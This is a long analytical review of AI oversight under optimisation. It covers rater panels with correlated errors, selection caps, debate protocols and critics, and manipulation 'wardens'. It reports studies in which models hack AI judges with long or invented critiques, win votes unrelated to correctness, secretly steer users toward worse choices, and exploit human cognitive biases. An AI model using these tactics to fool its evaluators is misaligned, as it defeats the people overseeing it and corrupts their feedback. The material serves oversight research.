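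No evaluator made a mistake in this experiment. The preferred answer in each pair was more useful, so better rater training or a larger panel would have produced the same labels. A comparison records which answer won but not why, so training on comparisons reinforces everything the winners have in common. By the strict definition this isn't exploitation, because the evaluators would have approved the answers even with full understanding. They would presumably have objected to the pattern across answers, but nobody can see it in a single pair.

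Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. A cap on selection would slow such a bias down, but finding it is harder. Their detector, which looks for answers that fall into two distinct groups, had a false-positive rate of 56%.

### How the bound wears out

Even when manipulative outputs are rare, the selection bound rises with their base rate. Suppose one in 10,000 outputs is manipulative before selection, and that this rate grows tenfold with each new generation of models. The bound for best-of-16 sampling is then 0.16% for the first generation, 1.6% for the second and 16% for the third. Going from 16 draws to one would offset little more than one of these tenfold increases.

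The tenfold rise is an assumption. The policy comparison by Gao and colleagues doesn't test it, because they measured how much a policy exploits a reward model, not how often a fresh model misleads people. A developer could estimate the trend by having evaluators judge unselected answers from each new base model on tasks with known solutions.

The base rate can also rise when developers reuse old preference ratings, even if they start each generation from a clean base model. Hahm and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two clean models, in which bias and quality had no link, on the preference data that the tampered model had produced. The share of biased answers rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In a separate test, best-of-n sampling amplified the bias even when only 5% of the pairs in an otherwise ordinary dataset were biased.

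Repeated rounds of selection can also undermine a limit on selection, because their effects multiply. If a developer trains each new model to imitate the previous model's best-of-4 winners, $k$ rounds can have the same effect as a single best-of-$4^k$ selection. The table tracks the frequency of a manipulative output that starts at 0.01% and wins whenever it appears.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | Worst-case share of the output | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
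|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 4 | 0.04% | 0.64 |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 0.16% | 1.84 |
| 4 | Best of 256 | 2.5% | 4.55 |
| 6 | Best of 4,096 | 34% | 7.32 |

The simpler bound gives 41% after six rounds. Each new model is only 0.64 nats from its predecessor, so a developer who compares only successive versions sees six small changes. A limit therefore has to apply to the total drift from a model whose base rate someone has checked. It should cap the product of the selection factors, because a limit on KL divergence can still let rare outputs become much more common. A cap of 16 would allow two rounds of best-of-4.

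A total limit doesn't rule out fresh feedback. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit of collecting new ratings along the way. If a developer divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and fits a new reward model in each, the final score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that the distances add up across rounds, neither of which they tested. New ratings correct the reward model where it has drifted from the evaluators' judgments, but they can't correct a mistake that the evaluators repeat in every round.

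### What a larger panel can average out

Adding raters is the usual answer to evaluators' mistakes, and it works as long as the raters make different ones. Suppose $K$ raters each give a score whose error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two raters' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of their scores has variance

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\left(K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2\right) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

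Adding raters shrinks the second term in the last bracket but does not change the first. When $\rho$ is 1, a hundred raters are as unreliable as one. In general, $K$ correlated raters are as reliable as $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$.

| Correlation between raters' errors | 5 raters are worth | 50 raters are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50 | None |
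| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a developer who pays for 50 raters instead of five gets less than one additional independent opinion.

Majority voting also makes errors more common once training has pushed the average person's error rate above 50%. Wen and colleagues' readers accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after. If five such readers voted and their errors were completely independent, the majority would accept 33% of the wrong answers before RLHF, fewer than a single reader, but 77% after it, more than a single reader. Requiring all five to approve would lower the rate after RLHF to 12%, but it would also reject many good answers.

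Training on a panel's verdicts can also raise the correlation. In the earlier worked example, only one manipulative answer in ten exploits a weakness that all five raters share, but those answers make up 98% of the manipulative answers the panel approves. If the developer trains the next model on approved answers, nearly all its manipulative answers will exploit the shared weakness, so the panel, which cut the bound by a factor of about ten in the first round, will cut it by only about 2% in the second. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same concentration for subtle errors. Developers therefore can't treat a correlation they measured before training as a fixed property of their raters.

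AI judges' errors can be strongly correlated. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models on judging whether a solution was correct, given the reference answer. The best were right about 89% of the time. Three judges with that accuracy and independent errors would reach 97% by majority vote, but combining the top models added only 0.06 percentage points. Some of the shared errors may come from the automatic answer key, and judges from a few model families probably resemble one another more than people do.

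The same limit applies to reward models. Developers can train several and combine their scores into an ensemble, so that the policy has to score well with all of them. In their review of earlier research, Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that reduce overoptimization. They cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) that found, in the words of its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

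Hahm and colleagues tried a relative of the ensemble called WARM, which averages the internal weights of several reward models trained with different settings. The bias towards mentioning AI still reached 100%, and rose faster than with two other robust methods, which held it to 59% and 67%. However, the policies from those two methods beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, against more than 90% with WARM. Averaging could do little to remove the bias because the models had all learned from the same tampered preferences. Repeating the process with new ratings reduced the bias by the fifth round, again with a smaller gain in quality.

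### Five hundred and seven human judges

The most direct evidence on panels of people comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), a study of debate with 507 people recruited through Prolific. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

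Each participant chose between two statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of at most 100 words per side, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true, and the participant could ask it questions. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback.

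| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate helped people, but consultancy did not. When Carro and colleagues tested whether what people learned carried over to a related question on the same topic, accuracy was 58.4%, which they could not distinguish from guessing.

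Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. Those who had read a debate on the question itself were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they stated a confidence of 85 or more, which they did in 27.6% of judgments. That explains why weighting votes by confidence did well. In a training pipeline, a developer could discard the unsure verdicts and keep a smaller, more accurate set of labels. This would stop working once a model learned to make evaluators confident in wrong answers, and consultancy already raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

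The size of the gains is less certain than the p-values suggest. The single judges started at 41.3% accuracy, well below both chance and the 50–52% in the other conditions. If some of that was bad luck, their second answers would have moved back towards 50% even without the debate. The reported percentages fit 92 people, of whom 15 more were right at the end than at the start. The voting results also come from a reanalysis of data from people who had already taken part in the debate conditions. Even 65% accuracy would be a poor training signal, since more than a third of the labels would be wrong.

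These data give a rough idea of how much human errors overlap. If three judges were each right 61.3% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 66.7% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, as one would expect if the judges shared some of their errors. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 72 panels, so the uncertainty is roughly 11 points either way, and independent errors would fit the data too.

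Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people who had read a debate discussed it for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among people who discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Juries chosen for their differences

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes a theoretical case for panels with varied members. As Carro and colleagues summarize it, systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury could reduce that risk. This fits the formula for correlated raters. If everyone on a panel misjudges the same kind of claim, a debater can win by steering the argument to such a claim, and adding more judges of the same type won't help. Fewer claims will fool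 a majority of judges who make different errors.

Carro and colleagues tested parts of this with AI judges, whose beliefs and variety they could control. They instructed each judge to start from a true or a false general belief. Panels had three or seven judges, either all copies of Claude Sonnet 4 or a mix of five models with different demographic personas. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not improve final accuracy under any procedure.

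In the uniform panels, judges who deliberated tended to side with the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three, minority judges with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected themselves 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The correct minority judges switched more often even though they had reported greater confidence. When the rules required consensus, accuracy in panels that began with a correct majority fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

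The pattern reversed in mixed panels. In panels of seven, correct minority judges switched to the wrong answer 11.1% of the time, and mistaken ones corrected themselves 27.8% of the time. Deliberation raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but lowered that of uniform panels by about three points. In panels of three, the difference between mixed and uniform panels was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

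These results are for AI judges, and Carro and colleagues did not find the same yielding among people. They also can't say whether the mix of models or the mix of personas made the difference. They did not test simple voting with a diverse panel, though voting was the best procedure for people. The safer lesson for developers is to collect verdicts separately and combine them by vote, because discussion did not help human panels and made uniform AI panels lose some of their correct answers.

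The experiment also does not address the main worry about stronger models, because the debaters argued for statements that the researchers had assigned and were not trained against these judges. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average cases, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata are concerned with the worst claims that a debater could reach. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where models did train against an AI judge, the judge became less reliable during training.

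Variety in a panel probably matters most when the members can check different things. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training with less and less human input, observe that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. Five raters who read the same persuasive answer are all relying on one source. If one runs the program, another looks up the citations and a third works out the answer without seeing the model's, a single misleading passage can't fool all three in the same way.

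A shared AI assistant can undo this variety. That may be why, on items the model got wrong, the panels Shi and colleagues studied did worse with its suggestions than without them.

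## Can AI assistance let evaluators keep pace?

The main reason to expect that hardening only delays exploitation is that unaided evaluators hardly improve from one year to the next. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* likewise argues that RLHF should start to fail at some point, because the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate doesn't rise with AI progress. AI help could change this, because a developer can give evaluators a better assistant each time a better model appears.

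If the assistant is always one generation behind the model being judged, both improve at about the same pace, and the outcome depends on whether evaluators' skill with an assistant rises as steeply as the model's skill at misleading them. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues ran, the overseer's skill rose faster, but every player was a language model. A human evaluator also has to understand the assistant's advice and judge correctly when to follow it, and those abilities don't improve when a new model comes out. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists as an open problem whether people tend to ignore such help or follow it uncritically.

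### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Researchers have worked out the theory of one form of AI assistance, debate, in some detail. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so researchers hope a person can judge a hard question by settling a few small disputed points. As with panels, the danger is systematic error, because a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards small questions of a kind that people reliably misjudge.

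A proposal from May 2025 tries to build in a tolerance for such errors. It treats the human judge as an oracle, a source that takes a question $x$ and returns an answer. It then assumes that people are seldom wrong, without assuming that anyone knows where:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[\text{the human is wrong on } x] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution over questions, and $\varepsilon$ might be 1%.

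One debater, the proponent, defends a statement, and the other, the opponent, tries to refute it. The opponent also chooses a rule that marks certain questions, and whenever a marked question goes to the human during the debate, the opponent may replace the human's answer with any other. The rule may mark at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions drawn from $\mu$.

A statement that rests on a single human judgment fails because the opponent can overrule that judgment. A statement supported by 100 separate judgments, any 60 of which would be enough, survives if the opponent can overrule only a few. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proponent can win exactly when some argument for the statement would hold up even if any $\varepsilon$-fraction of human answers were wrong. Such an argument holds up despite the answers that really are wrong, whichever they are, as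 long as they make up no more than an $\varepsilon$-fraction.

The opponent's rule would be far too long to use if written out in full, so the proposal replaces it with a frozen copy of the opponent, which the developer saves at the start of the debate. For each question, the copy outputs whether it would overrule the human, and is then reset so that it keeps no memory. To check that the copy stays within its allowance, the developer draws questions from $\mu$ and counts how often it overrules the human. The copy has to plan its whole strategy in advance, which may be very hard.

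A deeper difficulty is that $\mu$ could describe either the questions people ordinarily face or the questions that trained debaters end up asking them, and the two can be very different. Suppose $\mu$ covers a million ordinary questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so the opponent may overrule 10,000 of them. If a debate consults the human only 100 times, the opponent can overrule every answer. Most true claims would then fail along with the false ones.

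If $\mu$ instead describes the questions the debaters ask, the opponent can overrule only about one answer in 100, and an honest proponent has a chance. But the developer must assume that people err on at most 1% of those questions. This assumption is much bolder than the one about ordinary questions, because training rewards debaters for finding questions that people get wrong. The developer can at least read these questions in the debate transcripts, and could test people on any with known answers.

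One reader of the proposal made a similar objection with a thought experiment in which an oracle replaces the human. The oracle always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, which no general method can determine. The debaters argue about one program, and the proponent can't prove the answer without the oracle. The opponent can overrule every oracle answer relevant to this program, because questions relevant to it make up a tiny share of all possible questions about programs. The proponent loses, although the oracle never made a mistake. The objection assumes that the opponent picks its rule after seeing the main question. This is true in the version with a frozen copy, because the developer saves the copy only after the debate has received its question.

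Another reader asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ on questions without known answers. One reply was to compare ordinary judges with teams of experts who have more time. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the trained system stops making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. The second method finds the largest error rate a developer can allow for while the system still makes progress, which may be smaller than the rate at which people err.

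### A critic that trains with the model

Experiments on training with debate have used AI judges instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

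In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's.

| What the solver trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
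|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge who also read a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| The right answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The paper's headline figure, that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, thus means 2.1 of 4.7 points. The more useful benefit is that with a critic, accuracy lasted and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Without one, the solver learned to win votes in ways unrelated to mathematics, and the judge's written reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer without an answer key wouldn't have known when to stop training.

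The critic seems to have helped because it was learning too. In preliminary experiments, a fixed critic gave no better results than no critic. This supports the idea that an assistant has to improve along with the model, and counts against giving evaluators one good assistant and leaving it unchanged through a long training run.

Without constraints, however, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. The judge was biased towards long text, and as the critiques grew much longer, the critic soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers expect debate training to lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They restored the balance with word limits, which worked at up to 150 words but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. So AI help lasted in this experiment only when combined with a limit on output length,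 the kind of measure that optimists about stacked limits recommend.

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, and the solver hacked it sooner. Adding a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, brought accuracy almost back to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. More debate can therefore make up for some loss of judging ability. But even with the extra turn, the weakened judge became less reliable during training about as fast as the normal judge did.

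Mathematics problems are an easier case than most of what human evaluators rate because they have one right answer. In a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, solvers became more accurate while critics increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers attribute part of the difference between the two studies' results to that study's easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training.

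### When a critic helps the judge

A separate experiment helps explain why a critic can improve one judge but not another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, either agreed or disagreed. In the comparison condition, the model defended its own answer without a critic. No model was trained on the judges' verdicts, so the experiment measures how accurate the verdicts are but does not test whether they stay accurate under optimization.

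Debate improved the judge in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, while the rate at which they rejected right answers hardly changed. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the better improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

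In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true in the other two pairings. When gpt-oss-20b judged alone or heard only the proposer, it did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that share fell to 16–31%, because the judge summarized the critic's opinion without testing it.

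The critic's first message produced nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, the judges' final scores were within three points of the critic's, so the judges in effect took on the critic's accuracy. This helps evaluators keep pace as long as critics improve, but it makes a judge's reliability depend almost entirely on the critic's.

The three pairings that benefited were also the most capable, which is encouraging. But two of them worked on the logic puzzles and none of the unsuccessful ones did, so Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of capability from that of the task. They also cite earlier research which found that larger models are better critics and that their outputs are harder to criticize. If the assistant comes from the same generation as the model being evaluated, both effects apply, and it's unclear from the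 evidence which grows faster.

### People who defer to the answer

A well-known early success with human judges depended partly on a factor that shrinks as models improve. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, longer conversations should have led to more correct answers.

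Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, and the model is right on a share $m$ of all questions, whether or not the person knows them. The pair is then right on $k + (1-k)m$, which beats the model by

$$k(1-m)$$

With $k = 0.3$ and a model that is right 60% of the time, the pair reaches 72%, 12 points more than the model alone. When the model is right 95% of the time, the gain is 1.5 points. If the newer model has also learned what this person knows, the gain is zero. The person seems to oversee the model well at first but never catches a mistake outside their own knowledge. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on a reading task with long stories. Participants had too little time to read the stories in full,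 so few could have known the answers already.

In their own main experiment, 106 English-speaking freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they first recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be right. Then they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written for that particular answer to guide the research.

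The guidance did not improve accuracy. People were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although people moved further towards its right answers than its wrong ones. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took that as support. Domain experts later reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggested lines of research likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

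These people had far more time than ordinary raters. Recchia and colleagues had earlier run a simpler experiment with 192 people, all of whom could chat with GPT-3.5. Half had no other help and were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). The other half also read the model's arguments for each of the two answers and were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. Both experiments used basic aids and models that are now several generations old. They barely tested debate, so the result is not a verdict on it. But it does set a demanding standard for any aid, which is to do better than an evaluator who accepts the model's honest best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using a more elaborate method with a frontier model had met that standard. The gains that Carro and colleagues later found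 from debate don't meet it either, because their consultant argued for whichever side the researchers assigned.

### Rhetoric inside a debate

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a debater can gain an advantage from style. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each six-turn debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a bonus for a correct answer.

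The researchers wrote 68 debates: one plain debate for each of four stories, and 64 altered versions. In each altered version, one side's arguments were written to exploit a known weakness in human judgment: the pull of first impressions, a preference for longer text, a tendency to miss logical fallacies, or respect for technical language. Half of the alterations favored the true side and half the false side.

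They moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four weaknesses ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. By the calculation used earlier for a persuasive style, if the rhetoric raised a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 58.6%, training at $\beta = 10$ would make it about 32 times as common relative to the alternatives.

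Only 30% of the participants could say which side had used the rhetoric. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Neither comparison shows that teaching people to spot rhetoric or look for physical evidence would help, because the people who did so may have been better judges anyway. Both kinds of training would be cheap to test.

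Three features of the design probably push the estimate up. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and turned none of them the other way. They left the opposing side's text unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the rhetoric, although debate is supposed to encourage opponents to do so. They also instructed the models to use these styles. However, a model trained for many steps against real evaluators might find stronger styles than the ones the researchers chose.

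The study has no group that judged a single answer without a debate, so it can't show whether debate makes people more or less vulnerable to rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the true side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the first pair may just have been easier. Overall, judges were right about half the time, so their error rate was far above the small $\varepsilon$ that the modified debate needs, although people in that protocol would answer much smaller questions than who committed a crime.

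### An adviser who watches the conversation

Some assistants have the narrower job of warning people about possible manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 120 people. Each person made four decisions after chatting with an AI model: which candidate to hire, whether to give a coding assistant access to their files, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the chats, the model secretly tried to steer them towards a particular choice, usually a worse one. For half the participants, a second model, the warden, read the conversation and could privately advise the person, but could not block or edit anything.

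An AI warden reduced the manipulative model's success rate from 65.4% of decisions to 30.4%. The reductions ranged from 19 percentage points in the hiring task, where the result was not statistically significant, to 45 in the investment task. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator (Gemini 2.5 Flash against Gemini 3 Flash), so a warden can help without being as capable as the manipulator.

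Simulations with language models in place of people support the same conclusion. Manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Most of the benefit came from having a warden at all. Wachowiak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the simulated person to be sceptical, and it did nearly as well as some of the wardens. The warden may partly work as a general warning, like the paragraph of text that Orchinik and Rand found effective.

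Like a general warning, it also made people warier of good advice. When the other model was honestly trying to help, the warden lowered the rate of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often manipulation happens. If it occurs in a share $s$ of conversations and both kinds of bad decision cost the same, the warden improves decisions overall only when

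$$35.0\,s > 8.6\,(1-s)$$

or when $s$ is above about 20%. At the base rate of one manipulative output in 10,000 from the earlier worked example, a warden that behaved the same way would spoil roughly 2,500 good decisions for each manipulation it stopped. For training, the balance is less lopsided because wrongly rejecting an output does less harm than wrongly approving one. A developer could also call on the warden only for outputs that look suspicious, or train it to raise fewer false alarms, as Wachowiak and colleagues plan to do.

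None of the manipulators in this study had trained against a warden. The DeepMind results suggest that this matters a great deal, since a fixed critic was no use there once the solver could adapt. A persuader rewarded for every decision it won would learn which messages the warden lets through. The experiment therefore supports fixed assistants only against a manipulative model that has not practised on them. That is closer to the situation of a user in deployment than to that of an evaluator in a long training run.

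### Who checks the assistant?

An assistant can fail to notice a flaw, or it can help to hide one. The first kind of failure is easier to calculate. Suppose the evaluator and the assistant each miss a share $p$ of the bad outputs, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. An output gets past both with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses this relation to calculate how much a second checker helps. If both checkers miss 10% of bad outputs and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If the correlation is 1, 10% still get past, the same as with one checker.

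*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Putting those values into the formula gives a rough idea of the consequences, though forecasting errors may not overlap as much as misses in reviewing.

| Correlation of misses | Bad outputs that get past two checkers who each miss 10% |
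|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 (typical of people) | 2.8% |
| 0.77 (the three AI models) | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10% |

At 0.77, the second checker catches only about a fifth of what the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same architecture. An assistant that improves with each generation may therefore become less independent of the model it is checking. Using a different developer's model would help somewhat. According to the calculation in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, one reviewer of a different kind is better than any number of similar ones when shared components cause even a modest share of the misses.

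Debate between copies of one model has the same limit. A copy can expose a flaw that it recognizes, including one that the other copy introduced on purpose, but it is unlikely to catch an honest mistake that both would make. Debate therefore protects better against deception than against shared mistakes. This suits the problem of exploitation fairly well, since persuading a judge of something false often involves claims that the model could have checked.

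Human evaluators could provide the independent judgment that is missing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that human reviewers and generative models fail in different ways because they learn by different processes from different data, though it concedes that even people working independently make some of the same mistakes because some problems are hard for everyone. But human evaluators add independent judgment only if they keep using their own after an assistant gives its opinion. Recchia and colleagues had participants commit to a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, yet doing research still left them more confident in its mistakes.

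The other kind of failure, an assistant that misleads the evaluator, is the harder part of the regress. A developer can choose a weaker model that it trusts, as Wachowiak and colleagues did, but a strong opponent may learn to get past that model during training. The developer can instead use a model as strong as the one being judged, but then the assistant's honesty is as doubtful as the judged model's. Debate takes the second approach and relies on rewards to keep the assistant useful, since a critic gets a higher reward for exposing a real flaw than for staying silent.

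The DeepMind researchers tested this by instructing the players to mislead. Solvers told to give wrong answers soon abandoned the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward. With the normal judge, their accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. Training did not correct critics told to mislead when they faced the weakened judge. They kept inventing flaws, and the judge kept believing them. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

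The researchers say instructions are a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive might not stop so readily. The judges were also AI models, and humans may be easier or harder to fool with invented flaws. UK AISI notes that in 2020 studies with people at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by building arguments whose flaws were hard to find. A newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, is designed to prevent the second tactic, and the agenda lists a trial with human participants among the work still to do.

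## What hardening costs a developer who competes

A panel of five raters takes five times the hours of a single rater, and a developer that caps selection gives up some quality that a rival may keep. Hardening can keep pace only if developers keep accepting the extra hours and lower quality as models improve. They may run out of qualified people or time long before they run out of money.

### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

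Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons and has five raters spend ten minutes each on every one. Wen and colleagues also allowed ten minutes for checking a program. The ratings would take about 83,000 hours and cost $4.2 million at $50 an hour. The table compares this with a cheaper version and with an expert version whose pay and time are invented.

| Raters per comparison | Minutes each | Pay per hour | Total hours | Cost | Full-time raters needed to finish in six weeks |
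|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | $50 | 16,700 | $0.8 million | 69 |
| Five | 10 | $50 | 83,300 | $4.2 million | 347 |
| Five experts | 30 | $200 | 250,000 | $50 million | 1,042 |

In 2023, $4.2 million would have been comparable to the cost of computation for a leading open model. Summify, a website that summarizes podcasts automatically, lists an estimate of $6–8 million for the human preference data behind Meta's Llama 2 and $3–6 million for its computation. An automatic summary is weak evidence, but better public comparisons are scarce because leading developers rarely publish what a training run costs. These developers clearly have the money, though. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. Even the expert version of the budget is less than a thousandth of that.

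The expense does matter to smaller teams. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000 over six weeks. At five raters per comparison and $50 an hour, that would buy 12,000 comparisons. He writes that many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

The budget also counts every label as usable. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. A strict panel adds to the waste. If all five raters must approve an answer and each independently rejects one good answer in ten, the panel rejects 41% of the good answers.

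Developers have more trouble finding skilled raters than paying them. According to Lambert, the companies that supply raters don't have enough of them, and developers have to book mathematics and coding raters weeks ahead. Screening shrinks the pool further. Wen and colleagues, for example, kept only 10 of their 20 programmers. If a developer could find only 50 people qualified to judge a subject, the 83,000 hours would take them about 42 weeks of full-time work.

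Time is the other tight constraint. The comparisons should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in their answer patterns. A developer therefore can't stockpile ratings before the model exists. Lambert describes weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with the first weeks spent on calibration. If raters start falling for a new trick, the developer has to retrain them and collect again. Three consecutive six-week rounds would take 18 weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a delay of only six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, LessWrong).

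### What short outputs and early stopping give up

Length limits may save rater hours, but they remove information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an early experiment on debate with human judges, 16 of the 21 judges answered a questionnaire afterwards. Of them, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge, 38% saw no difference, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. But 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, which take few words, so a fixed format that reserves space for quotes might keep most of what judges use. Sixteen people's impressions can't show whether longer arguments made them more accurate, and the word limit that Hackenburg and colleagues tried suggests that extra length also helps the persuader.

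A cap also leaves long work without direct feedback. Yang and colleagues observe that human evaluation becomes more expensive as models reason longer and take more steps. A developer whose model writes 2,000-line programs can't learn much about them from ratings of 150-word answers. Showing raters a short summary of each program doesn't solve this, because the model writes the summary.

Lambert describes another trade-off, which he credits to a question from the AI researcher John Schulman. A person who writes a prompt may reward answers that flatter the beliefs in it, so perhaps someone else should rate the answers. But in a conversation, the next message has to follow the preferred reply in real time, so separating the two roles would make it impractical to collect ratings.

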